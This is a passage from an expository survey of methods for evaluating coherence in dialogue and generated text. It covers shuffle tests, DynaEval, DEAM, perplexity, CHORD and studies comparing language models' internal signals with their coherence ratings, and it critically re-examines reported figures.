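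Whether two statements contradict each other depends on who makes them. Marta can love the sound of the clock and her friend can hate it, and the conversation is still coherent. But speakers shouldn't contradict themselves or forget what their partner has told them, for example by asking Marta whether she owns a clock. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of long conversations, includes an example of self-contradiction in which a language model explains how to set up an e-reader and says to register the device after connecting to Wi-Fi. The user later remarks that, now the Wi-Fi works, all that remains is to choose a book. Most of the leading models at the time agreed, even though the device still had to be registered. Agreeing fits the user's last remark, so the mistake can be noticed only by remembering the earlier turn.

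People also change the subject, which makes global coherence hard to define for casual chat, but it is easier to define when the conversation has a purpose. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), in which an AI agent talks to a user about a programming problem, defines global coherence across all the agent's turns. The agent should steer the conversation towards a solution, ask questions when it needs more detail, and end the conversation properly.

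### Picking the next utterance from a hundred

Mohiuddin and colleagues retrained their five coherence models on data from a 2019 competition in choosing replies. The Advising conversations simulate a student talking to an academic adviser. The Ubuntu conversations come from an online chat channel about the operating system, where several people may talk at once. Each test item is the start of a conversation with 100 candidates for the next utterance, only one of which is real.

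To turn this into a coherence task, the researchers added each candidate reply to the conversation and had the model score the whole. The conversation with the true reply should score highest. They trained the models on about 50,000 conversations from each source, with 20 wrong replies per conversation.

Recall-at-1 is the share of conversations in which the true reply ranks first. Random guessing would give 0.01. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wrong replies that score below the true one.

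| | Advising, recall-at-1 | Advising, pairwise accuracy | Ubuntu, recall-at-1 | Ubuntu, pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 0.004 | 47.16% | 0.007 | 47.48% |
| Neural grid | 0.057 | 56.15% | 0.18 | 73.18% |
| Lexicalised grid | 0.046 | 57.66% | 0.15 | 74.39% |
| Transferable | 0.067 | 66.62% | 0.045 | 70.94% |
| Unified | 0.022 | 54.33% | 0.035 | 74.49% |
| Median competition entry | 0.14 | – | 0.55 | – |
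| Best competition entry | 0.564 | – | 0.761 | – |

The best coherence model on Advising ranked the true reply first in about 18 of 269 conversations. On Ubuntu, the worst competition entry (0.24) beat all five models. The paper states that every model did better than chance, but the entity grid scored slightly below chance on both datasets.

An accuracy of 74.49% is compatible with a recall of 0.035 because the true reply has to rank above 99 other replies. At that accuracy, it ranks below about a quarter of them, which puts it 26th on average (1 + 99 × 0.2551 = 26.3). If the comparisons were independent, it would come first with probability 0.7449⁹⁹, or less than one in a trillion, and it would have to win 99.3% of its comparisons to come first half the time.

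Real comparisons aren't independent, because some conversations are much easier than others. This is how the neural grid reached a recall of 0.18 despite a slightly lower pairwise accuracy than the Unified model. It ranked the correct reply first in 18% of conversations and must have averaged about 67% pairwise accuracy in the rest, whereas the Unified model's mediocre performance was more even across conversations. Anyone choosing a model to select replies would therefore prefer the neural grid.

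The competition results come from the full test sets, but Mohiuddin and colleagues left out conversations with fewer than 7 or more than 50 utterances, and those where the true reply was not among the candidates. Leaving out conversations with no true reply to find should have made the task easier, so the filtering is unlikely to explain the models' poor results.

Nobody rated the candidates, so this experiment measures how well models select the next utterance, not how far they agree with human readers. A wrong candidate may still be a sensible reply, especially if it is as general as "thanks, that worked". Such candidates limit how high recall can go, but the best entries still scored far above the coherence models. Training on the task itself wasn't enough to make these models perform well, though it had seemed to be enough for the Unified model on translations.

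### DynaEval: replaced and shuffled utterances

To compare scores with human ratings, researchers need a score for a whole conversation. *DynaEval* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) computes one from a graph in which every utterance is a node. Each link records who spoke the two utterances and which came first. In long conversations, where the topic may have changed, the model links an utterance only to those within a set distance.

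DynaEval learns by pairwise ranking from two kinds of damaged conversation. In the first, an utterance is replaced with a random one from another conversation. In the second, one speaker's utterances are shuffled while the other speaker's stay in place. Zhang and colleagues considered a complete shuffle too easy to detect.

The model was trained and tested on three collections of conversations between people: Empathetic Dialogues, PersonaChat and DailyDialog. It preferred the original to the damaged copy in 85% to 99% of pairs. But some of the damage was easy to detect. Averaging the similarity of neighbouring utterances alone identified the original in 93% of pairs for shuffled PersonaChat conversations, against about 63% for the other two collections. PersonaChat speakers change topic more often, so a displaced utterance is more likely to land among utterances about something else.

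The human ratings come from FED, a set of about 125 conversations. Roughly a third are between two people, and the rest are between a person and an older chatbot, Meena or Mitsuku. DynaEval's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.423 with the coherence ratings, compared with 0.809 for agreement between the human raters.

A model that is good at detecting damaged conversations may still agree poorly with human ratings of coherence. S-DiCoh, an earlier model that reads the utterances in sequence, recognised up to 84% of conversations with a replaced utterance and up to 90% of those with shuffled utterances, but its correlation with the FED coherence ratings was only 0.038.

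### DEAM: altering the meaning

In *DEAM*, Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue that newer chatbots rarely make errors as crude as a random utterance. Ghazarian had also led the work on damaged story outlines, and DEAM applies a similar idea to dialogue. It alters a representation of the utterances' meaning, then has a language model write the new text.

The representation is a graph called an Abstract Meaning Representation, in which the nodes are concepts and the links show how they relate. In one conversation, speaker A asks whether B has watched *Sesame Street*. B used to, when the kids were young, and liked Oscar the Grouch, who seemed realistic. A liked Oscar too and wonders why he is green. B answers that he was once orange. DEAM makes B contradict this earlier opinion as follows:

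1. A parser turns B's first reply into a graph. "I liked Oscar the Grouch" becomes the concept *like-01*, with one link (ARG0) to the person who likes and another (ARG1) to Oscar. "He seemed realistic" becomes *seem-01*, linked to *realistic-03*, which is linked to "he".
2. The program copies this part of the graph. It replaces *like-01* with *hate-01* and leaves both links as they were. It also marks *seem-01* with negative polarity, which means "not".
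3. It attaches the altered copy to the graph of B's last turn.
4. A language model turns the graphs back into text. After the remark about orange, B now adds, "I hate Oscar the Grouch, he doesn't seem realistic."

The same conversation illustrates DEAM's other three alterations. To introduce irrelevance, the program replaces "watch" with "listen", and the language model adds the missing "to". For inconsistent reference, "he" becomes "they". To reduce engagement, the program deletes A's question about why Oscar is green, so B's remark about orange no longer answers a question.

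A RoBERTa classifier then learns to distinguish the original conversations from the damaged ones. Ghazarian and colleagues also trained the same classifier on the same conversations damaged in older ways. Each older method combines shuffling with replacing or inserting utterances, so there is no result for shuffling alone. The table shows Spearman correlations with human coherence ratings on FED and on DSTC9, a set of 2,200 conversations between people and chatbots from a 2020 competition.

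| Damage used in training | FED | DSTC9 |
|---|---|---|
| S-DiCoh's method | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| An earlier method by Vakulenko and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| DynaEval's method | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| DEAM's four alterations | 0.47 | 0.19 |

The classifier trained on DEAM's examples could also recognise shuffled and replaced utterances, while the classifiers trained on the older kinds of damage did no better than guessing on DEAM's examples.

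The gain on FED is large, but as with the story outlines, part of it may come from recognising machine-written text, because a language model wrote the damaged examples but not the intact ones. The graphs leave out tense, among other things, and the rewriting introduces errors unrelated to the four alterations. For example, B's "I used to when my kids were young" becomes "I used to be when my kids were young". Recognising such signs of machine writing would help on FED, where a third of the conversations contain no machine text and people rated the chatbots' conversations as less coherent.

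Two results suggest that the classifier learned more than this. It detects shuffled human utterances, which no machine has rewritten. Leaving out any one alteration also lowered the FED correlation from 0.47 to between 0.34 and 0.41, although some of that drop may be due to chance because the set has only 125 conversations.

Every conversation in DSTC9 includes a chatbot, so a metric can't distinguish them by whether they contain machine text. DEAM's advantage there is only 0.04 to 0.05. With 2,200 conversations, that advantage may well be real, but a correlation of 0.19 is of little use for judging a single conversation.

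DynaEval's results are hard to reproduce. When Ghazarian and colleagues retrained it on the conversations they used for DEAM, its correlation with FED coherence ratings was −0.36, and the version trained on Empathetic Dialogues got 0.17 instead of the original 0.423. They suggest this is because they used too few damaged copies, but they also write that they used the released model for the second comparison, in which case the number of copies couldn't explain that result. An outside test in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) supports the original paper, with a correlation of 0.547 with FED's ratings of overall quality, compared with the 0.482 Zhang and colleagues had reported.

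In the same test, DynaEval's correlation with overall quality on DSTC9 was 0.101 for individual conversations but 0.727 for the average scores of the competing systems. *SelF-Eval* (2022), which learns from conversations with varying numbers of replaced utterances, reached only 0.173 for individual conversations. The older metrics could distinguish the chatbots of 2020 fairly well but were poor at rating individual conversations, much like shuffle-trained models with summaries.

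### Conversations with newer chatbots

There seems to be no published test of whether DynaEval or DEAM can still tell current chatbots apart. They may not be able to, because the errors have changed. *Soda-Eval* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) compared 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 with an earlier study of chatbots from before 2022. Irrelevant replies had fallen from 48% to 0%, but coherence errors (contradicting or ignoring earlier information) had barely changed, at 15% and 14%. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of its dialogues, which probably made it easier to keep replies relevant. Even so, a model trained to detect utterances from unrelated conversations is trained on an error that has become rare, while the contradictions used to train DEAM are closer to the errors that remain.

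Newer metrics can also get the order of systems wrong. In *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had students chat with six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and rate the conversations. Competitors then tried to predict the ratings with models of fewer than 13 billion parameters. All the automatic metrics gave Mistral high scores relative to the other chatbots, but the students ranked it significantly lower. The students didn't rate coherence, but they did rate relevance, which is the closest quality to it. The best correlation with their relevance ratings was 0.234, from simply prompting Llama 3.

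*Dialogue SWE-Bench* has a more encouraging result for coherence itself. Its LLM judge put 84.3% of 51 pairs of agents in the same order as human raters. The 51 pairs included only those whose human ratings differed significantly, so the figure doesn't cover agents with similar ratings. Agreement on the ratings themselves was moderate, with a weighted kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.51.

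LLM judges have had more trouble identifying individual incoherent conversations. In *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024), GPT-4 identified 2 of 12 incoherent dialogues and GPT-3.5 identified one. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) repeated the exercise with stronger judges, including GPT-5 and o3, on 600 dialogues in six languages. Ten language professionals marked whether each dialogue contained incoherence, irrelevance or any of six other faults. The judges recognised faultless dialogues about as well as people did, but people were significantly better at finding every kind of fault except uninterpretable text. GPT-4.1 helped select the dialogues by flagging faults, so the set probably contains too many faults that a language model can detect. The chatbots were open models of modest size, and another language model played the user, so the results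 may not carry over to real users. Newer judges may also do better.

Two 2026 studies reach opposite conclusions about whether language models' coherence ratings match people's. In *StoryMI*, which generates therapy conversations, the two sets of ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.10 in absolute value). In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, the correlations were very high. However, they were about equally high for every quality rated, which would also happen if both people and models were mostly responding to how good a reply was overall. The wording of the question may matter too. In *StoryMI*, the models' ratings correlated better with people's (0.36) on "progress", meaning whether a conversation advances logically without repeating itself. This definition is close to what *Dialogue SWE-Bench* counts as coherence.

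## Scoring without shuffle training: likelihoods and hidden states

A language model can do the shuffle test without being trained for it, because it usually assigns a scrambled text a lower probability than the original. This avoids teaching the model to recognise shuffling, but an improbable text is not always incoherent, and some contradictions hardly change a text's probability. CHORD, a measure from 2026, uses a language model's internal state instead of its probabilities. It responds to contradictions, but it scores collections of texts rather than individual ones.

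### Comparing likelihoods

Laban and colleagues suspected that their RoBERTa model had mostly learned to spot shuffling, and proposed giving the shuffle test only to models never trained on shuffled text. That rule would exclude ALBERT, whose pretraining includes judging whether two stretches of text are in the right order. However, a classifier similar to the RoBERTa model later did best in Steen and Markert's tests on summaries.

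GPT-2 qualifies because it only learned to predict the next word. The log-likelihood of a text adds up the logarithms of its predictions:

log P(text) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(word n | words 1 to n − 1)

The version with the lower total is classified as shuffled. In the clock story, "clock" in the last sentence might have a probability of 0.3, because the story has already mentioned a clock, and contribute ln 0.3 = −1.2. In the scrambled copy, the same sentence comes before any other mention of a clock, so the probability might be only 0.01 and the contribution −4.6. This difference shrinks later, when "an old clock" becomes easier to predict, so the result depends on the sum over all the words.

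BERT and RoBERTa don't predict words from left to right, so Laban and colleagues hid each word in turn, had the model predict it from all the others, and averaged the log-probabilities. The table shows accuracy in percent on about 1,000 documents of each kind, each cut to 20 sentences.

| Model | *Wall Street Journal* | US bills | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 47.2 | 92.0 | 74.8 |
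| GPT-2 medium | 91.2 | 98.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 73.2 | 99.3 | 90.6 |
| BERT base | 73.2 | 96.1 | 86.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 82.3 | 94.8 | 96.7 |

Most of these scores are high for models with no training on the task. Laban and colleagues conclude that larger models do better, but on news GPT-2 large scored 18 points below GPT-2 medium, a gap far too large to be chance with 1,000 documents. GPT-2 base did slightly worse than random guessing on the same articles. The paper doesn't explain either result, and it gives GPT-2 medium's accuracy on news as 91.2% in one table and 95.3% in another, so readers should treat the news figures with some caution.

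Like the ranking models' scores, log-likelihoods are hard to compare between different texts. A summary that is longer or has more unusual names tends to have a lower log-likelihood, however well it reads. *Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives* (2025) stays closer to the original method, scoring chains of events by comparing their likelihoods with those of shuffled copies.

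### Shuffling in blocks

Laban and colleagues also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences while keeping the order within each block. Their six-sentence example describes Jesse and Hayden's daily trips to the park for the fresh air, then Hayden's coffee and Jesse's tea. Shuffling it in blocks of three swaps the two halves, so four of the six sentences still follow the same sentence as before.

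| Sentences per block | People, news | GPT-2 medium, news | GPT-2 medium, bills | GPT-2 medium, Reddit | GPT-2 medium, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 89.5 | 94.5 |
| 3 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 84.2 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 53.8 | 77.9 |

The paper contrasts the model's fall from 94.5% to 77.9% with human accuracy that stays around 95%, but the human figures are for news only, while the model's average covers all three sources. On news, at the largest block size, humans score 94.0% and the model 85.3%. That gap is probably real, though it rests on 100 human tests. Most of the fall in the model's average comes from Reddit, where nobody measured human accuracy. A rambling personal story may have several acceptable orders, so readers might struggle with it too.

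The human readers were the researchers and a hired proofreader, and they took about 40% longer when the shuffled blocks were three to five sentences long than when they were smaller. They were trying to identify the original, which is easier than noticing a problem in ordinary reading. A 20-sentence document has 19 boundaries between sentences, and shuffling it in blocks of five can disturb only three of them. Someone who read only the shuffled copy might find it slightly disjointed rather than incoherent.

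### Where the surprise falls

A text's total probability does not show which words made it improbable. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) averaged surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, over chosen parts of a text. With the smallest GPT-2, fully shuffled five-sentence stories had higher surprisal than the originals 86% of the time. They then shuffled only the sentences before the last one and measured the last sentence's surprisal. It was higher after the shuffled context only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The corresponding figures for dialogues were 96% and 72%.

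In one of these stories, someone reluctantly joins friends at a club, dances terribly, breaks a friend's toe and is asked to stay home the next weekend. The ending still makes sense if the broken toe is mentioned before the friends' love of dancing. Beyer and colleagues noticed several endings that still made sense after shuffling, so some of the model's apparent failures were reasonable. They collected no human judgements, so the number of reasonable failures is unknown.

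Their other tests changed the content while keeping the order:

- In the StoryCloze test, GPT-2 found the implausible ending more surprising in 61% of stories, compared with the 74.62% that Jwalapuram and colleagues' trained model reached on a similar set.
- When they replaced "as" in its causal sense with "since", GPT-2 preferred the original only 28% of the time. But "since" can also mean "because", so the altered text may be perfectly coherent. When "as" was about time, GPT-2 preferred it to the six alternatives 81% to 100% of the time.
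- DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, should find "I am a kindergarten teacher" more surprising from a speaker who has just claimed to be a nurse than from somebody else. Across 4,041 contradictory pairs, it did so 59% of the time. Some pairs were only doubtful contradictions, such as wanting to be a famous artist and being a kindergarten teacher.

They also compared pronouns with repeated descriptions. After a sentence about a man at the top of a ladder, "you can't see him yet" reads better than a version that repeats the whole description. GPT-2 scored the pronoun version better in only 42% to 56% of cases, depending on the source. Averaging may be part of the reason, because after "the man at the top", the rest of the repeated phrase is easy to predict and lowers the average surprisal.

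Surprisal can also match human readers when they are wrong. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on short Dutch texts from reading experiments. In one text, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple, which is incoherent because she had not eaten one before. Yet the models assigned the final "apple" lower surprisal here than in a version where the fruit she did not eat was also a pear. Human readers had shown the same effect, reading the incoherent sentence faster when the text had already mentioned an apple. Sharing this illusion helps surprisal predict how a text reads to people, but it is a fault when the goal is to check whether the events fit together.

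### Low perplexity without coherence

To compare texts of different lengths, researchers usually convert the log-likelihood into perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−log P(text) / n)

If every word had a probability of 1/20, perplexity would be 20. Perplexity corrects for length but still gives better scores to any text that the model can predict easily.

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* demonstrates the problem using a "generator" that lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, starting with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of", and repeats the list until it has 1,024 tokens. GPT-2 large gives this a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 for human web text and far below the 110.5 for MDLM, a real text generator. Repetition probably explains most of the low score. Even if the first 400 tokens were so improbable that their perplexity was about 2,000, perfect prediction of the repeats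 would bring the overall figure down to 19.6.

Perplexity agrees with human readers much better when the text isn't designed to exploit it. In the paper's ratings for 12 trained generators, perplexity has a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with human preferences, almost the same as the 0.67 for Nemotron, the LLM judge the paper recommends. The preferences used here are based on 35-word excerpts, so they mainly reflect local fluency. Nemotron differs from perplexity on the nonsense generators, which it and two of the other three judges ranked below every trained one. Perplexity also has a theoretical limit. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that if a certain kind of transformer predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence with very low perplexity that it predicts wrongly.

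Some recent work nevertheless uses the word "coherence" for predictability. In *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garcés Arias (2026) defines it as the running average of a text's log-probabilities under the language model OPT-2.7B, while acknowledging that logical consistency and continuity involve more than this. Across 250 machine-written continuations, quality ratings had a correlation of just 0.146 with how closely this average followed its course in human texts, and 0.536 with the same comparison for diversity, meaning a lack of repeated word sequences. Because this kind of "coherence" is predictability, its low correlation is not evidence that readers care little about how sentences connect.

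### CHORD: comparing two collections

Besides the probability of the next word, a language model computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that every layer produces at each token. Takmaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of a Dutch GPT-2 to tell which of four versions of a story the model had read, two coherent and two incoherent. It was right 71.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. This figure is probably somewhat high, because the test portion had only about 30 texts and the result comes from the best stage of training. It still suggests that the hidden states contain information about coherence.

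CHORD, which Liu and colleagues introduced in their 2026 paper, uses such states without training the model any further. It works in four steps:

1. It puts each text into a fixed prompt, which ends "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:".
2. Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, reads the prompt. CHORD doesn't ask it for the word. It takes the hidden state at the last token, from the third-to-last layer, which is a list of 5,120 numbers.
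3. It does this for a collection of generated texts and a collection of human ones.
4. It measures how far apart the two sets of hidden states are.

The measurement starts with the similarity between two hidden states, a and b:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them, and σ is the median distance between human texts in a separate sample. Identical states have a similarity of 1, states at the distance σ have 0.61, and the value approaches zero as they move apart. The score is then

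CHORD = average k within the generated texts + average k within the human texts − 2 × average k between the two

This score is the squared maximum mean discrepancy. If the two collections have the same distribution, texts are as similar across collections as within them, and the score is close to zero.

In a simple example, each state is a single number, σ is 1, and the human collection has two texts, at 0 and 1. The average similarity within that collection is 0.80, counting each text's comparison with itself. If the generated texts are at 3 and 4, their average is also 0.80, but the average between the collections is only 0.04. The score is then 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.04, which is 1.53 when calculated from unrounded values. If the generated texts are also at 0 and 1, the score is zero.

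Now suppose the generator writes the same text twice, at 0. That text has the same state as a human one, so nothing is wrong with it, but the score is still 1 + 0.80 − 1.61 = 0.20 because the collection is less varied than the human one. CHORD therefore can't identify which text in a collection is incoherent, and a collection can score high even if all its texts are coherent. Liu and colleagues describe it as "coherence-aware" rather than a measure of coherence alone. The score also depends on the human collection, so comparisons between generators are only meaningful if they use the same human collection and texts of the same type and length.

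### Nine kinds of damage

To find out what CHORD responds to, Liu and colleagues took 500 human passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit and damaged them in nine ways. A language model made four kinds of edit. It contradicted another sentence, reversed a cause and its effect, added a break such as "but the moon is made of green cheese", or changed the topic. Simple programs did the rest: they reordered sentences, shuffled words, repeated sentences, or replaced sentences with ones from unrelated documents or from diffusion language models. (These models write by refining many words at once instead of going from left to right.)

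As a control, the editing model also paraphrased the same passages without changing their meaning. A measure passes only if it responds more strongly to the contradictions than to the paraphrases. Because the same model wrote both, a measure could not separate them by recognising the model's style, a problem that affected the story and dialogue models trained on machine-rewritten text.

The table shows the results for the most severe version of each kind of damage, measured in standard deviations of the normal variation between samples of human writing. Severity differs between kinds, so the rows are not directly comparable.

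| Change | GPT-2 perplexity | UniEval | BARTScore | LLM judge | G-Eval | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1.1 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 16.2 | 9.9 | 84.3 |
| Reversed cause | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| Broken transition | 0.5 | 4.3 | −0.3 | 26.0 | 33.9 | 331 |
| Change of topic | 1.8 | 11.2 | −0.4 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 79.7 |
| Sentences reordered | 7.4 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 28.1 | 41.4 | 358 |
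| Words shuffled | 46.9 | 41.1 | 34.1 | 40.0 | 49.2 | 740 |
| Sentences repeated | 62.4 | 23.2 | 30.3 | 42.6 | 62.2 | 857 |
| Diffusion-model sentences | 62.4 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 49.0 | 75.4 | 1,150 |
| Sentences from other documents | 35.9 | 21.1 | 20.3 | 53.0 | 77.6 | 1,082 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

CHORD responded about 14 times as strongly to contradictions as to harmless paraphrases (84.3 against 6.0), whereas perplexity did not separate the two. Even remarks like the one about green cheese left perplexity almost unchanged. A language model wrote those remarks, and their fluent wording may be so easy for GPT-2 to predict that it hides the break in coherence.

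The most severe contradictions affect three sentences in every passage. With one contradiction per passage, CHORD's response was 28.1, well above the paraphrase. It responded less to reversed causes, scoring only 6.5 with one per passage. Across all levels of severity, it detected 10 of the 12 conditions that the language model had edited, and both misses appear to be milder versions of the reversed causes. Some of the edits may not damage coherence much. The paper's example changes "You may opt out at any time" to "You may opt in at any time", which a reader could easily accept. Liu and colleagues filtered out failed edits automatically but do not report checking with readers whether the remaining passages seemed incoherent.

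Few generators would contradict themselves in every passage, so developers would want to know how small a share of faulty texts CHORD can detect. The paper tests this only for unsafe content, using a prompt about harmfulness instead of coherence. CHORD flagged a collection of 1,000 answers when 5% of them were unsafe, but not when 2% were.

The choice of language model matters more than the formula for distance. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-2's hidden states with CHORD's distance, they detected three of the nine kinds of damage. With Qwen's states and a different distance, they detected all nine. The prompt also helped, raising the number of detected combinations of damage and severity from 30 of 40 with a neutral prompt to 38. But the model has to be able to follow the prompt. With the same prompt, GPT-2 large detected 8 of the 40 combinations and responded more strongly to paraphrasing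 than to damage in 19.

### Other evaluators and LLM judges

UniEval is a trained evaluator that answers yes-or-no questions about a text. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Asked whether a passage was coherent and logically consistent, it missed the contradictions and the reversed causes. BARTScore missed these too, along with broken transitions and changes of topic. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both metrics because they normally judge a text against a source, such as the article behind a summary. These passages had no source, so Liu and colleagues had to adapt the metrics.

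The LLM judges are a stronger comparison, because they used the same Qwen3.5-27B model as CHORD. One had the model rate each passage from 0 to 10. The other followed G-Eval, which gives the model a detailed rubric and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Both detected all nine kinds of damage at the highest severity. The model can therefore recognise contradictions when asked to rate the text, without any use of its hidden states.

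Liu and colleagues emphasise that CHORD's responses were much larger, but CHORD also responded more to harmless paraphrases, at 6.0 against 0.3 for the 0-to-10 judge. The judge did better proportionally, responding about 50 times as strongly to contradictions as to paraphrases, compared with 14 times for CHORD. The judge's exact ratio means little because 0.3 is so close to zero, but rewording clearly affected the judge less. CHORD can separate a damaged collection from normal human variation by a wider margin, which should help when the damage is slight or the collection is small. The judge also rates each passage, so an editor can find the bad ones.

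### Agreement with readers

Liu and colleagues compared CHORD with an existing set of 3,240 choices by human readers between texts from eight versions of GPT-2, which differed in size and in how they picked each word. The readers were asked, among other things, which text made more sense. CHORD's ranking of the eight versions had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, the highest of any measure tested.

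Eight versions make only 28 pairs, so the differences between measures are small. CHORD ordered 27 pairs correctly. The Fréchet-BERT distance, which compares the average and spread of BERT's hidden states, ordered 26 correctly, although it missed contradictions completely in the damage test. Perplexity ordered 24 correctly when Liu and colleagues scored it by how close it came to the human value. Even a measure of vocabulary variety, which ignores word order, was right on 22. Ranking these versions of GPT-2 evidently requires little ability to detect contradictions, so the 0.98 is weak evidence that CHORD's special sensitivity matters to readers. The comparison also leaves out the LLM judges.

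In a second study, two people compared 60 pairs of short texts, one written by a human and one by a machine, and chose the better and more coherent text in each pair. They agreed on 49 pairs. Human texts won 88.8% of the judgements against four diffusion and similar models. Against two versions of GPT-2, human texts won 47.5% and GPT-2 won 32.5%, with the rest tied. These results support CHORD's ranking of GPT-2 above the diffusion models, but give less support to the gap it finds between GPT-2 and people. CHORD scored fresh human text at 0.17, GPT-2 large at 19.84, and the diffusion and similar models at 51 to 58. With only 20 pairs for GPT-2, the readers' preference for human writing could be due to chance. Much of the gap between GPT-2 and human text in CHORD's scores may come from differences that readers don't notice or don't mind.

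The 0-to-10 judge produced the same broad order on longer samples, with human text first, GPT-2 second and the four diffusion and similar models last. It gave the human texts an average of only 3.96, perhaps because the samples were 512-token stretches that could run from one document into the next. Among the last four models, CHORD ranked LangFlow second and the judge ranked it last. One of LangFlow's samples consists almost entirely of "Arsenal", "REUTERS" and picture numbers. LangFlow lost 95% of the judgements in the human study, but ten pairs per model are too few to establish which ranking is right.

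## Stories with one contradiction: what language models register and how they rate

A language model can respond to a contradiction at the point where it occurs and still give the whole story a high coherence rating. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, Karin de Langis and colleagues measured this in six models, using pairs of stories that differ only in whether a later sentence fits. Newer and larger models have the same weakness to varying degrees. Language models can rank story generators well and detect badly damaged text, but a single rating often changes when someone rewords the question.

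### One sentence in two contexts

Each story has a coherent and an incoherent version, which share the opening, the ending and the target sentence and differ only in a passage in the middle. In both versions of one story, Mary orders a cheeseburger. In the incoherent version she is a vegetarian, while in the coherent version nothing in the earlier passage about her rules out the order. Only the context can make the target sentence wrong, whereas StoryCloze uses two different endings, and one can look odd by itself.

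Psychologists wrote 18 of the 25 pairs for experiments on reading, and most of these go back to a 1993 study. De Langis and colleagues wrote the other seven with help from Claude and revised them with feedback from psychologists. They report the same main findings when they use only the original 18 pairs.

In 15 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other 10, an event clashes with the setting. For example, Tim dresses in old faded jeans to go to a formal restaurant.

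### Three signals from the same models

The first signal is the perplexity of the target sentence, which should be higher after the conflicting passage. The second comes from the model's hidden state at the end of that sentence, which a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a cut-off) uses to tell the two versions apart. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled stories and tested it on pairs not used in training. The third signal is each model's rating of the story's coherence from 1 to 7, averaged over 30 versions of the prompt.

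The first three columns of figures show how often each internal signal separated the versions, in percent (chance is 50%). The last column is recalculated from the two average ratings.

| Model | Perplexity | Classifier at the target | Classifier at the story's end | Rating, coherent | Rating, contradictory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0 | 85.0 | 66.7 | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 |
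| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 94.2 | 81.7 | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0 | 95.8 | 81.7 | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.2 | 84.2 | 62.5 | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 84.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 |

The paper prints different values for the last column, and rounding can't explain the mismatch in five of the six rows. For instance, it gives 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.66 for Llama 3.1 70B. The main result still holds, because four of the six differences are below one point in both versions.

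The gap between hidden states and ratings was clearest in Qwen2.5 7B. The classifier separated 80% of the stories using the model's hidden states, yet the model's average ratings for the two versions were practically identical. Ratings of overall quality differed even less than ratings of coherence, by at most 0.39 points for any model. Asking a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent did not solve the problem either.

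The comparison favours the internal signals, as the researchers acknowledge. Perplexity and the classifier are both applied to the one sentence that matters, and the classifier is also trained on labelled examples. A model that rates the story has to find the problem without help and then judge how much it matters. One contradiction in an otherwise orderly story might reasonably lower the rating by only a point or two, and without human ratings on the same scale, there is no way to tell from the study how large the difference should be. One of the three prompts also used the word "quality" before defining the scale in terms of coherence, which may have blurred the question. Even together, these factors don't explain a difference as small as 0.02.

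De Langis and colleagues suggest that a model may lose access to the contradiction as it reads on, since the classifier did worse at the end of the story. They also suggest that the information may stay at the target sentence, where the model can still look it up, without being copied forward. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. The classifier is equally accurate at the end of the story for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but Llama lowered its rating almost three times as much. Qwen3 8B has one of the lowest accuracies there and the second-largest drop in rating.

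Qwen3 8B and R1-Distill-Llama 8B write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning sometimes produced false alarms. For example, Qwen3 wrote that it was "a bit odd" that a character did extra workouts before and after his walks, although nothing in the story conflicts with that.

The internal signals might also reflect surprise rather than incoherence. Coherent stories can contain surprising events too, such as a good plot twist, but the 25 pairs include no such stories to test this. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a study in which people and five language models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. The human stories had much higher perplexity (they were less predictable), but they also scored highest on an automatic measure of narrative coherence.

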